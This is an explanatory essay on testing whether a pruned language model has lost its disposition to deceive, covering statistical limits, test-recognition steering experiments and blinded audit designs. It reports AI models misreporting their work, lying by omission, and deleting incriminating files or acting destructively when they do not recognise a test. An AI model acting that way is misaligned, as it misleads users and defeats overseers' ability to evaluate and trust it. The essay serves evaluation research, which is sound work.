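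Tests that look for false statements miss other ways of misleading people. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model fake search results, hidden from the user, about the company disbanding its interpretability team amid a scandal. In some instances, the model lied by omission about Anthropic. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos ignored an instruction not to use macros, then added a variable suggesting that it had complied. To catch either, a tester has to compare what the model knew or did with what a reader would conclude.

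Rare deception is also easy to miss. If a model deceives in one situation out of 1,000, it will pass 100 independent tests about 90% of the time. When no deception appears in *n* tests, a rough upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, is

3 / n

A model that shows no deception in 100 tests could still deceive about 3% of the time, and lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without deception. Even then, the limit applies only to situations like those in the tests.

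The most serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that checked for this. Researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising tests, such as a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". They pushed the activations the opposite way while the model was in scenarios where it could misbehave.

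| Scenarios | Model said it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, test recognition inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

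Pushing along ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the first set, so disruption alone probably can't explain the result. In one scenario, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when one of the directions was inhibited. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

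Anthropic doesn't conclude that the model was strategically hiding bad intentions. Suspecting that it is being tested might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, and the intervention may have weakened its reasoning. The effect also varied widely between directions and sets of scenarios. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's similar finding that inhibition modestly increased a later model's cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggested that the later model might recognise misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same in real use.

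For a pruned model, all this makes a good test result less informative. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that their cut removed deception. A model without the trait would pass their tests 99% of the time, and a deceptive model that usually recognises tests would pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises their confidence only from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

If a deceptive model would pass only 20% of the time, the same result raises their confidence to 83%. Engineers therefore learn more from tests that deceptive models are likely to fail than from extra questions that most models pass.

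Researchers can weaken their evidence by using the same tests to choose a cut and to evaluate the final model. If they try 20 different cuts and keep the one with the best honesty score, that cut may just suit those questions. They need a separate set of tests for the final model, including kinds of deception that weren't used in the search.

### Stronger tests

A stronger behavioural test would give the model a real incentive to deceive and keep everything else the same. Testers could run a negotiation or game in two versions, one where a lie helps and one where it doesn't, after confirming that the model knows the truth. They could then calculate

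incentive effect = (deception rate when it helps) − (deception rate when it does not)

A large difference would suggest that the model deceives because it is useful to do so. To test whether the cut had an effect, researchers could compare the pruned model with the original and with a copy that had lost the same number of random weights, after giving both the same retraining as the pruned model. They should repeat the test after the model's final round of training, since that round could restore the disposition to deceive.

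Testers could also inhibit the model's recognition of tests while running the scenarios, as Anthropic did. They would need to find the activation directions for test recognition again after pruning, because cutting and retraining can change what a direction represents. If deception appeared only when they inhibited test recognition, they would have reason to distrust the model's earlier scores. If it still didn't appear, they might have missed the right directions.

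Relearning tests are less helpful here because deception is a general skill. A model that still understands people's beliefs will probably learn to deceive quickly, even if it has lost its old disposition to do so. Elicited performance is therefore a better test of whether engineers removed the ability to deceive than of whether they removed the disposition.

Evidence from inside a model may reveal what its answers hide. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware they were transgressive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer tool that turns activations into readable text. Engineers could use such tools to look for signs that a pruned model is leading the user to believe something it knows is false.

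Testers should not use the features they removed to check whether the removal worked. Kapelko's deception score for the model fell immediately after each cut, but he calculated it from the features he had just deleted, so it would have fallen even if the model were as deceptive as before. An independent detector is better, provided testers check that it still works after retraining.

People can misread what an accurate detector detects. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* describes an attempt to train one copy of a model to flatter users and another to write at excessive length. Simple classifiers could tell the copies' activations apart almost perfectly at one layer. Yet the two copies scored 0.407 and 0.409 for sycophancy, compared with 0.408 for a copy trained normally, and their answers were about the same length. The paper interprets this as hidden misalignment. A simpler explanation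 is that the training failed to create the traits and the classifiers learned to distinguish three slightly different sets of weights.

To find out how far to trust a test that finds no deception, one team could train deception into several models, confirm that it affects their behaviour in realistic situations, and apply a removal method to some of them. A second team, not told which models had been treated, would then try to identify those that still deceived. The share of deceptive models that the second team wrongly passed would estimate how often the tests miss the trait. That estimate might still be too low for deception that develops naturally, since a model may store it differently from deception taught by fine-tuning.
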